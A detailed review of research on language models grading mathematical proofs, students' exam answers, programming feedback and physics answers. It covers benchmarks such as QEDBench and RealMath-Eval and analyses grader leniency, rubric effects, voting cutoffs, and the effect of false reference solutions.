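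Part of the pattern may arise because a grader can only overscore a proof that has lost marks, and the proofs in combinatorics had lost far more marks than those in differential equations. A grader that was equally lenient in every field would therefore show a larger positive bias in combinatorics. This can't be the whole explanation, since the proofs in graph theory were almost as weak, yet GPT-5.2 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 showed hardly any bias there.

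The two most striking results also come from the two smallest fields. Complex analysis has only 30 proofs, five for each of six problems. If a grader gave 0 to all five proofs of one problem and graded the other 25 perfectly, its bias would be about −0.15, so a single difficult problem or faulty rubric could explain the whole effect. The evidence for generosity is stronger because generosity also appears in the 36 discrete mathematics problems.

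### Why graders pass flawed proofs

A grader might notice a flaw and still give 0.9 because a six-score scale makes it easy to take off a token amount. To test this, Gonzalez and colleagues asked the graders for a plain pass or fail, with 0.9 still the standard for a pass. Llama 4 Maverick and the other generous graders still accepted many proofs that the experts had rejected, so the scale doesn't seem to be the main cause of their generosity. The simpler question may have helped a little, but the paper gives no figures for this test.

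Lack of room to reason doesn't fully explain the leniency either. In some runs the graders could write an analysis of the proof, and they often described a serious flaw but still passed it. One problem asked for a function that belongs to one space and to no other space in the same family. GPT-5.2 Pro correctly explained that the proposed function also belonged to some of the others, but still gave the solution 0.5 for partial progress. In such cases the grader found the error but misjudged how much it should lower the score.

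A proof's appearance has at most a small effect on its score. The density of LaTeX, the code used to typeset mathematics, correlated at 0.17 with Qwen 2.5 Max's scores and 0.16 with Llama's, but at −0.04 with GPT-5.2 Pro's. Gonzalez and colleagues take this as a sign that heavy notation can lead the first two graders to give higher scores. But the two positive correlations each account for only about 3% of the variation in scores, and some of that could arise because better proofs contain more notation.

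A more serious weakness appears when the problem itself is wrong. One algebra problem asks for a proof of a false statement, and some solvers tried to prove it with false claims, such as that the polynomials in two variables over a field form a principal ideal domain, where a single element generates each ideal. Experts gave these solutions 0 or 0.25, but nearly every AI grader, including GPT-5.2 Pro, gave them 0.9. A majority vote would not have helped, because nearly all of them made the same mistake.

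Gonzalez and colleagues seem to have misread another of their examples. The problem is to prove that a network has only one minimum spanning tree (a set of links that joins every point with the lowest total weight) exactly when two properties both hold. This statement is also false. DeepSeek-V3 gave 0.75 to a solution that showed this with a counterexample and claimed that the second property alone was equivalent to having only one tree. They present the deduction as a penalty for telling the truth. But their own expert gave GPT-5 Pro's solution 0.25 because, after noticing that the statement was false, it tried to prove the same false claim about the second property. If DeepSeek-V3 was grading that solution or a similar one, 0.75 was too generous.

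The experts could be generous too. In one discrete mathematics problem, the task is to construct a symmetrical Venn diagram from identical convex polygons, which is impossible for six or more sets. The paper criticises Gemini 3 Pro for giving one attempt 0.5. An expert gave Claude Sonnet 4.5's attempt 0.75, despite commenting that the solution was wrong and the construction appeared impossible.

Some strange grades don't affect the leniency rates. Several times a solver timed out and returned only the problem followed by an error message. GPT-5.2 Pro gave these outputs 0.25 or 0.5, while the experts gave them 0. All of these scores are below the pass mark, so the verdicts agree, but training a model on GPT-5.2 Pro's scores would still reward it for returning an error message.

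In *Judge the Spec, Not the Proof*, Miranda (2026) replies to QEDBench that nobody should need to grade such proofs. Miranda argues that a model should translate the theorem into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and write the proof there too. Someone would then only have to judge whether the Lean statement has the intended meaning. Using Lean would have exposed the false algebra problem, because Lean would not have accepted any proof of it. Gonzalez and colleagues considered Lean but decided against it, partly because a model can prove an easier statement than the intended one, and it takes an expert to catch this. Miranda agrees that this check can't be automated.

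Formal checking is also a poor way to mark someone's work, though it is a good replacement for a grader when only the truth of the theorem matters. A Lean proof shows that the theorem is true, while a grader has to decide whether a particular written argument establishes it. If the model that translates a student's proof into Lean fills a gap along the way, the Lean version will pass and the gap will go unnoticed.

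### The two-rubric experiment

GPT-5.2 Pro drafted two rubrics for every problem, Gemini 3.0 Pro checked them, and the experts revised them to fit their own standards. The expert rubric accepts standard graduate-level theorems and lets a proof skip steps that a specialist would find trivial. The course rubric is for a student taking the relevant course and penalises using more advanced theorems that the student hasn't derived.

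GPT-5.2 Pro's scores had a correlation of 0.69 with the experts' scores and an MAE of 0.13 with the expert rubric, compared with 0.67 and 0.14 with the course rubric. (Giving every proof a 1 would produce an MAE of about 0.2.) Gonzalez and colleagues call this small difference between rubrics "rubric insensitivity". They conclude that a model's existing standards for proofs affect its grading more than its instructions do, so better prompts won't solve the problem. In their plain-language summary for the conference, they claim only that stricter rubrics don't fully solve it.

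The experiment is a poor test of the stronger claim because the experts graded only with the expert rubric. Suppose a proof correctly uses an advanced theorem, and the expert gives it a 1. A grader that follows the course rubric might have to give it 0.25, which counts as an error of 0.75. A grader that followed the course rubric perfectly would therefore agree less with the experts, while one that ignored both rubrics would agree equally well in both conditions. The small drop could mean that GPT-5.2 Pro mostly ignored the change of rubric, or that it followed both rubrics closely and they rarely required different scores. To tell these apart, some experts would have to grade with the course rubric too.

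All seven graders became stricter with the course rubric. Their leniency rates fell by 1.9 to 4.5 percentage points, and their harshness rates rose by 0.9 to 3.8. GPT-5.2 Pro's leniency rate fell from 38.0% to 34.4% and its harshness rate rose from 8.8% to 11.0%. DeepSeek-V3's leniency rate fell from 39.6% to 35.1% and its harshness rate rose from 12.3% to 16.1%. Some of the added harshness may be correct grading under the course rubric. Overall agreement hardly changed because the drop in leniency and the rise in harshness roughly cancelled out, much as they would if the pass mark had gone up slightly.

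The rubrics also have much in common, and both describe in detail what earns each of the six scores. The course rubric isn't always the stricter one. One published pair covers a problem about descents, the places in a reordered list of numbers where the next number is smaller. The answer includes a factor that can be positive or negative. The course rubric gives an otherwise sound proof with the wrong sign there 0.9, which is a pass, while the expert rubric puts sign errors at 0.75, which is a fail.

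QEDBench therefore compares two detailed rubrics for the same problem and finds that switching between them changes little. QEDBench doesn't test graders without a rubric, so this result doesn't conflict with ProofBench's finding that giving graders a marking scheme greatly reduced their error.

### How many graders must object

When several graders judge the same answer, the number of objections needed to fail it works as a second cutoff. Requiring fewer objections, like raising the pass mark, catches more bad answers but also rejects more good ones. Gonzalez and colleagues recommend using several graders because a model's pass rate depends so much on which one grades its proofs, but they analyze each grader separately in their main results.

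Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, tested different cutoffs on an easier kind of material. They had 14 models, most of them from 2024 and early 2025, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5, write feedback on the mistakes in 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students. The same models then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts labelled all the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid.

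Most graders accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback, so their leniency rates were above 75%, like Llama's in QEDBench. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but also accepted the least valid feedback, 83.8%.

Jain and colleagues estimated what share of each model's feedback was valid, and compared voting rules by their largest error across the six labelled models. With a majority vote, which needed eight of the 14 graders to call the feedback valid, the largest error was 14.8 percentage points. Calling all feedback valid would have given a slightly smaller one, 13.5 points. Much of the majority vote's error came from formatting problems, because nearly 10% of the verdicts were missing or unreadable and a missing verdict had the same effect as a vote against. Recovering most of these verdicts reduced the largest error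 to 4.8 points.

A veto by four graders did better still, with a largest error of 2.8 points. It caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback, compared with 19.2% for the majority vote, and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. It was also much less sensitive to missing verdicts. When all 14 graders return a verdict, requiring 11 votes to accept feedback is the same as requiring four objections to reject it. But if ten graders call the feedback valid, one objects and three return nothing readable, the first rule rejects it and the second accepts it.

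The veto's small error in the totals makes its individual verdicts look more accurate than they are. Of 1,000 pieces of feedback, about 925 would be valid and 75 invalid. The veto would reject about 42 of the valid ones and accept about 52 of the invalid ones, which is more than two thirds of the invalid feedback. Its total would still be off by only ten because the two kinds of error mostly cancel, as they did in DeepSeek-V3's pass rate in QEDBench.

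Lowering the cutoff further would not fix this. More than a quarter of the invalid feedback was missed by all 14 graders, so it would pass even if any single grader could veto it. Only 58% of the valid feedback was approved by all 14, and a single-grader veto could reject much of the rest.

Choosing the best cutoff also requires labelled data. Jain and colleagues chose a cutoff of four by comparing the results with the experts' labels. There is no reason to expect the same cutoff to suit proofs, where a much larger share of the answers is bad.

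Labelled data can also correct a pass rate directly. Jain and colleagues fitted the equation given earlier for $P$ to all 14 graders and all 14 feedback-writing models at once, using the experts' labels to estimate each grader's error rates. With no labels, the largest error was 15.8 points. Labels for one model's feedback reduced it to about that of the best voting rule. With labels for five of the six models, the average error on the sixth was 1.2 points. That average isn't directly comparable with a largest error across six models, but Jain and colleagues report that even the worst choice of five gave a smaller error than the best voting rule.

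For a single grader, the correction amounts to solving the equation for $g$:

$$g = \frac{P - L}{1 - L - H}$$

In the earlier example, GPT-5.2 Pro would pass 62% of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's proofs. With $L = 0.38$ and $H = 0.088$, the formula recovers the experts' figure of about 45%.

The method assumes that a grader's error rates are the same for every model it grades, which Jain and colleagues acknowledge is a strong assumption. If GPT-5.2 Pro's leniency rate on a new model's proofs were 43% instead of 38%, the corrected figure in this example would be about five points too high. The correction also multiplies random error in the pass rate by 1.9 for GPT-5.2 Pro and 4.4 for Llama 4 Maverick, so getting an equally precise estimate with a very lenient grader takes many more proofs.

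## RealMath-Eval: students' solutions and AI-written solutions

Language models wrote nearly all the answers graded in the studies so far. Students make different mistakes, so a grader that does well on AI proofs may do worse on students' exam answers. Mao, Xu and colleagues tested this in June 2026 with *RealMath-Eval*, a set of student and AI answers to the same problems.

The students' answers come from three rounds of high-school exams held in autumn 2025. Mao and colleagues selected 16 handwritten answers to each of 14 problems, 224 in all, on topics such as trigonometry, sequences and derivatives. They transcribed the answers and translated them into English. They then had small language models, several from the Qwen family, write another 224 answers to the same problems. The researchers told each model that it was a high-school student and asked it to show all its work. They didn't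 ask for mistakes, but these models are weak enough to make many anyway.

Experts scored both sets with a step-by-step rubric, written as running totals in the margin of the reference solution. A 3 beside a line means that an answer correct up to that point earns 3 points. Each grader saw the problem, the annotated reference solution and the answer to be graded, and gave a total score.

| Grader | MSE, students | MSE, AI | Exact match, students | Exact match, AI |
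|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 2.67 | 1.42 | 37.9% | 57.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.96 | 1.24 | 37.7% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.28 | 2.55 | 33.9% | 51.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7.57 | 7.12 | 25.9% | 37.4% |

RMSE is the square root of the mean squared error (MSE), so Gemini's typical error was about 1.7 points on students' answers and 1.1 on AI answers. (The paper's abstract gives an MSE of about 1.17 for the AI answers, but the detailed results give 1.24.) A second expert regraded 50 of the students' answers blind. The two experts gave the same score 82% of the time and never differed by more than a point, which gives an MSE of 0.18. All four AI graders therefore differed from the expert scores much more than the second expert did.

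DeepSeek-V3.2 graded both sets badly. Mao and colleagues say their prompt makes the grader reason before scoring, but its output format puts the score first. If DeepSeek-V3.2 ran without hidden reasoning, scoring first may have hurt its grading, as it did on Trojan-Bench.

### How many points count as a disagreement

Mao and colleagues count a difference of two or more points as a serious error because two points usually correspond to a real step in the solution. The table shows the share of errors at other tolerances.

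| Grader and answers | 1 or more | 2 or more | 3 or more | 4 or more | 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus, students | 62.1% | 26.3% | 11.2% | 4.0% | 1.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus, AI | 42.2% | 17.4% | 5.0% | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, students | 62.3% | 28.7% | 12.6% | 4.9% | 2.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, AI | 32.4% | 12.8% | – | – | – |
| GPT-5.2, students | 66.1% | 41.1% | 21.4% | 11.2% | 7.6% |
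| GPT-5.2, AI | 48.4% | 26.9% | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, students | 74.1% | 48.7% | 30.8% | 20.5% | 11.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, AI | 62.6% | 43.4% | 30.6% | 15.5% | 9.6% |

When even a one-point difference from the experts' score counts as an error, DeepSeek-V3.2 made only 1.2 times as many errors as Qwen 3.5 Plus on students' solutions, but it made five times as many errors of four points or more. The size of error counted also affects the comparison between students' solutions and AI-written ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 made errors of three or more points equally often on both sets, while Qwen made them more than twice as often on students' solutions.

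How strict a two-point tolerance is depends on the maximum score. The four cases that the paper describes in detail are all scored out of 14, where two points are equivalent to one point on the seven-point olympiad scale. Qwen's score was within two points of the expert's for 89% of the students' answers. If every problem was out of 14, the comparable figure for ProofGrader on ProofBench is 78%, though the mathematics there is much harder.

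The graders also look better on QWK. If every problem was out of 14 and scores were spread evenly within the low, medium and high bands that Mao and colleagues report, giving every student the mean score would produce an MSE of about 20. On those rough assumptions, Gemini's QWK would be about 0.93 and the two experts' QWK would be above 0.99. Gemini could therefore separate strong solutions from weak ones very well and still give many students a mark that an expert wouldn't have given.

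### Errors that the grader notices but doesn't penalise

In the first section's example of a wrong function with the right minimum, the student had replaced $2\sin x\cos x$ with $2\sin 2x$ instead of $\sin 2x$. Gemini 3 Pro identified this as a major error and the matching minimum as a coincidence. It still gave the answer 11 points out of 14, while the expert gave it 2. Gemini had applied a convention called error carried forward, in which the grader deducts points for a mistake once and gives credit for later steps that follow correctly from the wrong result. The expert gave no credit for the later proof because it was about the wrong function.

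In another problem, a sequence starts with $a_1 = t$ and continues with $a_{n+1} = 3S_n + 1$, where $S_n$ is the sum of the first $n$ terms. Students have to find the $t$ that makes the sequence geometric, meaning that each term is the same multiple of the one before. One student used only the first three terms to find $t = 1$ and a ratio of 4, and never showed that the pattern continues. In the next part, the student had to add up $4^{k-1} + k$ for $k$ from 1 to $n$, but left out the first power of 4. The resulting formula gives 0 for $n = 1$, where the correct total is 2. Gemini mentioned both mistakes in its explanation but took off only one point for the first and three for the second. It gave the solution 10 out of 14, and the expert gave it 5.

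Mao and colleagues sorted the 64 student answers that Gemini misgraded by two or more points. A language model assigned the first labels, and experts corrected them.

| Source of the disagreement | Cases |
|---|---|
| How much a calculation or copying error should cost | 26 |
| Gaps in the logic, such as a missing case | 20 |
| Skipped steps, undefined variables or unusual layout | 18 |

No cases fell into a further category, for valid methods missing from the rubric. The breakdown provides little information about when the grader was harsher than the expert, because the labelling prompt defines all three categories in the table as cases where the grader was more lenient.

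The grading prompt may have caused some of this leniency. It ends with an instruction to reward correct reasoning "even if presentation could be improved". In one triangle problem, a student stated the side lengths without the algebra that leads to them. Gemini gave full marks on the grounds that the student must have done the algebra, while the expert gave 9 out of 14. That is a reasonable reading of the instruction. Gemini's score for the wrong trigonometric function is harder to defend, because under the prompt each running total requires everything before it to be correct. But the prompt also calls for partial credit and doesn't mention error carried forward.

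Graders can also deduct too many points for a single error. On ProofBench, Ma and colleagues found that ProofGrader sometimes penalised a flaw twice, by withholding the points for several checkpoints and then applying a general deduction for a major error. As a result, a proof that made substantial progress could score 0.

Mao and colleagues compared three other ways of running Gemini on the students' answers with the original one, the baseline.

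| Method | Exact match | Off by 2 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 37.7% | 28.7% |
| Continue unclear reasoning before scoring | 36.6% | 33.9% |
| Verify every step before scoring | 35.3% | 34.8% |
| Vote among several agents | 38.8% | 31.2% |

RealMath-Eval concludes that changes to the prompt won't easily close the gap. However, none of the methods it tested included an instruction to be stricter about errors the grader had already found. The prompt for continuing unclear reasoning asks for the most charitable interpretation of the student's work, and the verification prompt asks whether the steps after the first error are consistent with it, which encourages the grader to give credit for those steps. Showing the grader two marked answers to the same problem, one good and one bad, should have conveyed the experts' standards better, but it hardly helped. Gemini's exact match rose only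 to 38.3% and its serious errors fell only to 26.0%, so at least some of the difficulty probably lies outside the instructions.

### Are students' errors less predictable?

Mao and colleagues think students' errors are harder to grade because they vary more and look less like text a model would produce. They collected the parts of answers where an expert had deducted points, 278 from students and 328 from models, and analysed them in two ways.

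An embedding model places each piece of text at a point in a space with many dimensions, with similar texts close together. The AI errors were an average of 0.114 from their nearest neighbours, compared with 0.176 for the students' errors. The AI errors also formed 27 tight clusters by a standard statistical criterion, while the students' errors formed six broad ones.

Some of this clustering probably comes from how Mao and colleagues produced the AI answers. They sampled most of the models more than once per problem, in some cases with little or no randomness, so one model could easily repeat the same mistake. Without the Qwen models' answers, the average distance between AI errors rose from 65% to 85% of the average distance between student errors. Part of that increase may only reflect the smaller number of AI errors left, but the contrast between AI and student errors depends on which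 models wrote the answers.

The other analysis measures how well a language model, Qwen3-8B, can predict the next step in an answer. Given the answer up to some point, the model assigns a probability to each word or symbol that could come next. Mao and colleagues took the highest probability it gave to any word or symbol in the step that actually followed, then kept the highest such value for each error. The average was 0.33 for AI errors and 0.11 for student errors. Two models from other families gave similar results, so the difference doesn't depend on using a Qwen model on Qwen answers.

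Neither analysis shows that unpredictable errors cause inaccurate grades. Both covered only the parts of answers that lost points, and students' correct steps may be just as unpredictable to a model. Mao and colleagues don't report a more direct test, which would check whether the students with the least predictable errors also received the least accurate grades.

There is independent evidence that models and students make different mistakes. In *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026), models role-playing school students predicted the difficulty of mathematics questions with correlations of 0.75 to 0.82, but did not reliably predict which wrong answer real students would choose. Models can come closer when the prompt asks for realistic errors. Keramati, Cao and colleagues tried this with short programs in *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026). In a blind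 comparison of 401 programs, they judged Claude Sonnet 4's errors functionally indistinguishable from students'. The models in RealMath-Eval were told only to solve the problem. AI answers with deliberately realistic errors would be a better comparison because they would show whether graders struggle with the kind of error or with something else about student work.

### Handwriting, missing steps and a small set of problems

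Only the students' solutions were transcribed and translated, and a misread symbol could turn a correct step into a wrong one. *EDU-CIRCUIT-HW* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how transcription errors affect grading, using 513 handwritten homework solutions about electrical circuits. Its GPT-5.1 grader matched the experts' deductions exactly on 74.5% of the solutions when it read transcripts that experts had checked. It matched them on 74.3% with Gemini 3's transcripts, although 38% of those contained an error, and on 56.9% with the worst transcriber's.

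Good transcription therefore does little harm to grading, and Mao and colleagues checked theirs against the original scans and removed answers with harmful misreadings. Misreadings in the circuit study mostly led to wrongful deductions, whereas Gemini was too generous in all four cases described in RealMath-Eval, so transcription probably explains only a small part of the gap.

A difference in the quality of the answers doesn't explain it either. Experts gave low scores (at most a fifth of the points) to 26% of the students' answers and 30% of the AI answers. They gave high scores (more than four fifths) to 30% of the students' answers and 25% of the AI answers. The AI answers were slightly worse, which should have made them harder for a lenient grader. These bands are broad, though, and an AI answer worth no points may be easier to grade than a student's answer worth 2 out of 14.

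Completeness is a more serious difference. The prompt for the AI answers asked for clear reasoning and all the necessary calculations, while students under exam conditions skip steps. The 18 disagreements over skipped steps and layout involve about 8% of the students' answers. Gemini's rate of serious errors was 16 percentage points higher on students' answers than on AI answers, so these cases could account for up to half of that gap. Gemini can't have been favoring answers from its own model family, because no Gemini model wrote any of the AI answers.

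The study has only 14 problems. If all the answers were independent, the gap of 16 percentage points would be about four standard errors. Answers to the same problem tend to resemble each other, so the true margin of error is wider. The gap is still probably real for problems like these, because both sets use the same problems and Qwen and GPT-5.2 also did clearly better on the AI answers. Its size could be quite different for other problems. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the difference in serious errors is small enough to be chance.

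AI graders sometimes do as well as human examiners on student work. Fox, Samra and Jung (2026), in *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark*, had models mark answers to mock papers for the GCSE, the exam that pupils in England, Wales and Northern Ireland take at about 16. Two examiners had independently marked each of the 6,013 mathematics answers, 44% of which included handwriting. Gemini 3.5 Flash's average QWK with the examiners was 0.86, compared with 0.84 between the two examiners. All three researchers work for Medly AI, the company that set the mock exams.

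Differences between the questions probably explain much of the contrast. Fox and colleagues' mathematics example asks for the highest common factor of 84 and 126 and is worth two marks, one for the method and one for the answer, so a marker has few decisions to make. In a 14-point solution, the marker must decide how much credit to give every line that follows an early mistake.

### Does writing style sway graders?

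Students' answers are also less tidy than AI answers. To test whether this affected grading, Mao and colleagues took 72 students' answers that Gemini had misgraded by two or more points and had a model rewrite them in textbook style, keeping all the errors and omissions. Gemini was still off by two or more points on 64 of them and matched the expert's grade on only two. Mao and colleagues conclude that the difficulty comes from the reasoning, not its presentation.

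The rewriting was a weak test because it didn't make the students' work look more like AI writing by the paper's own measure. The average probability of the next step fell from 0.11 to 0.06, further from the AI figure of 0.33. One would also expect the test's result if most of the disagreements were about how many marks to deduct for an error, since tidier notation doesn't settle that.

Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Calculation to Adjudication* that style influences graders of mathematical answers. Their graders were open models from 2024, such as Llama 3.1 70B. The models were given two answers to a problem, but no reference solution, and had to judge whether both, one or neither was correct. An answer counted as correct if its final result matched the known one.

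When exactly one answer was right, the graders tended to pick the stronger model's answer even if it was wrong. On difficult competition problems, Llama 3.1 70B picked the right answer 95% of the time when it came from Qwen 2.5 14B and the wrong one came from the much weaker Gemma 2 2B. When Gemma was right and Llama 3.1 70B itself had written the wrong answer, it picked the right one in only 14.5% of 62 cases. Stephan and colleagues suggest that this happens because stronger models write more convincingly. But a grader with no reference solution has to solve the problem itself, and it is likely to repeat a mistake that it or a similar model has already made. This could produce the same pattern even if style had no effect.

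Stephan and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to predict the graders' verdicts from word frequencies or from patterns of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. The classifiers were right about 70% to 75% of the time, which the researchers take as a sign that graders largely ignore the reasoning. But always guessing "both correct" would have been right 50% to 55% of the time, because each grader gave that verdict that often. Even a perfect grader's verdicts might be partly predictable from these features, since they give clues to the problem's difficulty and to which model wrote the answer, both of which can help predict whether the answer is correct.

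Experiments that change the wording but not the answer give better evidence. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), adding a plausible explanation to a wrong answer made 14 graders about 13 percentage points less likely to reject it on average. Deliberately persuasive explanations had no greater effect than plain ones. The results varied widely between models, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when they came with an explanation. The test wasn't specific to mathematics.

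Mao and colleagues found that graders were more accurate on AI answers than on students' answers. If fluent explanations made graders lenient, we would expect the opposite, because AI answers explain every step and should therefore be graded most leniently.

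## University physics: correct, false and missing reference solutions

A grader that relies on a reference solution will also rely on any mistakes in it. Physics questions are good for testing this because most have a definite result, and changing one number makes the solution false. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Criterion-referenceability determines LLM-as-a-judge validity across physics assessment formats*, as part of a wider comparison of AI and human marking at Durham University. Yeadon also led *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, a separate study of false steps in physics solutions.

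The graders were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1. Each returned only a mark, without writing out any reasoning first. Yeadon and colleagues also averaged the five marks to make a panel score.

### Questions, essays and plots

The table gives the rank correlation with human marks when the graders had no solution or mark scheme.

| Task | Items | Human reference | Single graders | Panel |
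|---|---|---|---|---|
| University exam questions | 771 | The person who set the question | 0.61 to 0.69 | 0.70 |
| School and textbook questions | 1,151 | Majority of three markers | 0.72 to 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Short essays | 275, in 55 scripts | Average of five markers | −0.01 to 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Plots from a laboratory course | 1,400 | Three markers | 0.84 to 0.91 | – |

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote all the answers to the exam, school and textbook questions, because no student answers were available. Graders in RealMath-Eval were more accurate on AI answers than on students' answers, and Yeadon and colleagues treat their results for questions as an upper bound. The school and textbook questions are also easy to mark. Most are worth one or two marks, and 720 of the 1,151 come from GCSE papers or from A-levels, which English pupils take at about 18. On the longer university questions, the graders'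 average error was 20% to 25% of the available marks.

Only three of the graders accepted images, so the others did not mark the plots. The three graders' high correlations are partly due to the wide range of quality among the submissions. Each of the 100 submissions had 14 plots worth five marks apiece, and the AI-generated submissions averaged 40.7 out of 70, compared with 64.3 for the students'. A grader that could only separate these two groups would already rank the submissions fairly well. Claude had the highest rank correlation, 0.91, but its totals were off by an average of 6.6 marks, while pairs of human markers differed by 2.4 to 5.2. Gemini's totals were off by an average of 4.2 marks, and it was the only grader within the human range.

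### What a false solution does to the marks

For the school and textbook questions, Yeadon and colleagues repeated the marking twice, once with the official solution and once with a false one. DeepSeek-V3.2 produced the false solutions by making one mechanical change to each official answer, such as flipping a sign, doubling the main number or changing it by a factor of ten. The error in the table is the MAE as a share of the available marks.

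| Grader | Error: none | Error: correct | Error: false | Rank correlation: none | Rank correlation: correct | Rank correlation: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 13.5% | 8.6% | 38.3% | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 12.7% | 6.7% | 25.1% | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9.4% | 7.1% | 21.6% | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.6% | 10.8% | 36.4% | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.59 |
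| Grok 4.1 | 11.6% | 10.2% | 38.5% | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Panel | 13.1% | 8.5% | 31.7% | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

The panel's error was nearly four times as large with false reference solutions as with correct ones, but its rank correlation only fell from 0.88 to 0.77. Separating the 652 answers that the human markers gave full marks from the other 499 helps explain how both can happen. Yeadon and colleagues report the panel's error on the full-mark answers, and the error on the rest can be calculated from the totals.

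| Answers | No solution | Correct solution | False solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full marks from humans | 8% | 8% | 47% |
| All others | 20% | 9% | 11% |

A correct reference solution improved grading only for the flawed answers. A false one made grading worse almost only for the correct answers, which lost about half their marks. The flawed answers had few marks to lose, since the humans had given them only about 9% on average. The panel's error on them was 11 points, so it can't have given them more than about 20%. Correct answers still averaged about 53%, so most of them ranked above most of the flawed ones.

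Suppose the humans give six answers marks of 1, 1, 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, and a panel with false solutions gives them 0.6, 0.4, 0.6, 0.2, 0 and 0. The average error is 28% of the marks, but the rank correlation is 0.95. On a one-mark question, a single grader that rejects a correct answer has to give it 0, which ties it with the wrong answers, but if two of a panel's five graders accept it, the panel gives it 0.4. This is probably why the panel's correlation with false solutions was higher than any single grader's.

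The surviving ranking should give little reassurance to a teacher whose answer key contains an error. These figures include one answer per question, so the correlation compares answers to different questions, each graded against its own false solution. If the ranking used raw marks rather than shares of the available marks, the correlation also partly reflects that longer questions carry more marks. In an exam, all students' answers to a question are graded against the same false solution. If the grader follows that solution on a one-mark question, every correct answer gets 0 and only students whose answers contain the key's mistake earn the mark.

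The prompt also contained instructions that encouraged the graders to trust the solution. They were to mark by comparison with it, be strict and not invent criteria beyond it, although they could give credit for a correct alternative method. The experiment therefore shows what graders do when told to follow a false solution, and they may act quite differently if asked to check it first. The prompt without a solution had no instruction to be strict, so part of the benefit of the correct solution may come from the stricter wording.

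Yeadon and colleagues also looked at questions on which all five AI graders made the same extreme mistake. With no solution, all five gave full marks to 13 answers that the humans had given 0. Providing the official solution reduced this to two. One of the 13 questions asks for the total force on the bottom of a swimming pool. The graded answer, about 4.2 million newtons, is the weight of the water, but the textbook's answer of 28 million also includes the force of the air pressing down on it. The reference solution helps here mainly by showing which quantity is required.

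The number of correct answers that all five graders rejected rose from nine without a reference solution to 12 with one. One such answer said that a 100-metre football pitch is 9.361 yards longer than a 100-yard pitch. The textbook rounds this to 9.4, and the graders gave the unrounded answer a score of 0. A reference solution doesn't help with such cases unless it also states how far an answer may differ from it.

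Writing out its reasoning before the mark helped DeepSeek-V3.2 about as much as having the official solution. Its error was 18.5% with neither, 10.8% with reasoning alone, 11.2% with the solution alone, and 6.6% with both. Reasoning did not reliably protect against false solutions. When the solutions were false, written reasoning reduced the error from 36.9% to 25.3%, but a DeepSeek model with built-in hidden reasoning had an error of 39.1%.

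### Grading a problem the grader can't solve

On ProofBench, o3 with no context overscored proofs most on problems it couldn't solve. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested this connection between solving and grading on 160 finance questions and 40 questions in mathematics and reasoning. Experts judged 1,200 answers by six models as correct or incorrect, and five of those models then graded the same answers. Each grader had also answered the questions itself, so the researchers could separate the questions it got right from the ones it got wrong. The table gives the graders' kappa with the experts.

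| Grader | Solved, no reference | Solved, human reference | Not solved, no reference | Not solved, human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

Without a reference, the graders did little better than chance on questions they had got wrong. A correct reference raised the average kappa on these questions from 0.12 to 0.65. GPT-4o's kappa was higher on questions it couldn't solve (0.81) than on those it could (0.59), but this doesn't show that it grades them better, since the mix of right and wrong answers probably differs between the two groups. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) had already noted that a model could grade correctly with a reference after answering the question wrongly itself.

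When GPT-4o graded questions it had got wrong, using its own answers as references, its kappa was only 0.13. Whether the reference is correct matters more than who wrote it. On questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five graders reached 0.61 with its answers as references and 0.69 with human ones, and the margins of error overlap. A reference taken from an unrelated question made no clear difference (0.50, compared with 0.46 for no reference), but a subtly wrong one reduced kappa to 0.21. Kappa depends on the verdicts themselves, so false references lower it, just as they raised the panel's absolute error in the physics study. However, Krumdick and colleagues found cases in which a grader identified the reference as wrong and overruled it.

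False references also occur outside experiments. Krumdick and colleagues took their 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, a widely used benchmark with references written by GPT-4, and found that 15 of the 40 references had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning.

These graders date from 2024, and newer ones can solve many more of the questions they are given, so a missing reference should affect their marking less. Some evidence from physics suggests that it does. In *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026), Gemini 1.5 Pro and OpenAI's o1 were the least reliable at marking derivations without a rubric, while the best model's marks correlated at 0.83 with human marks.

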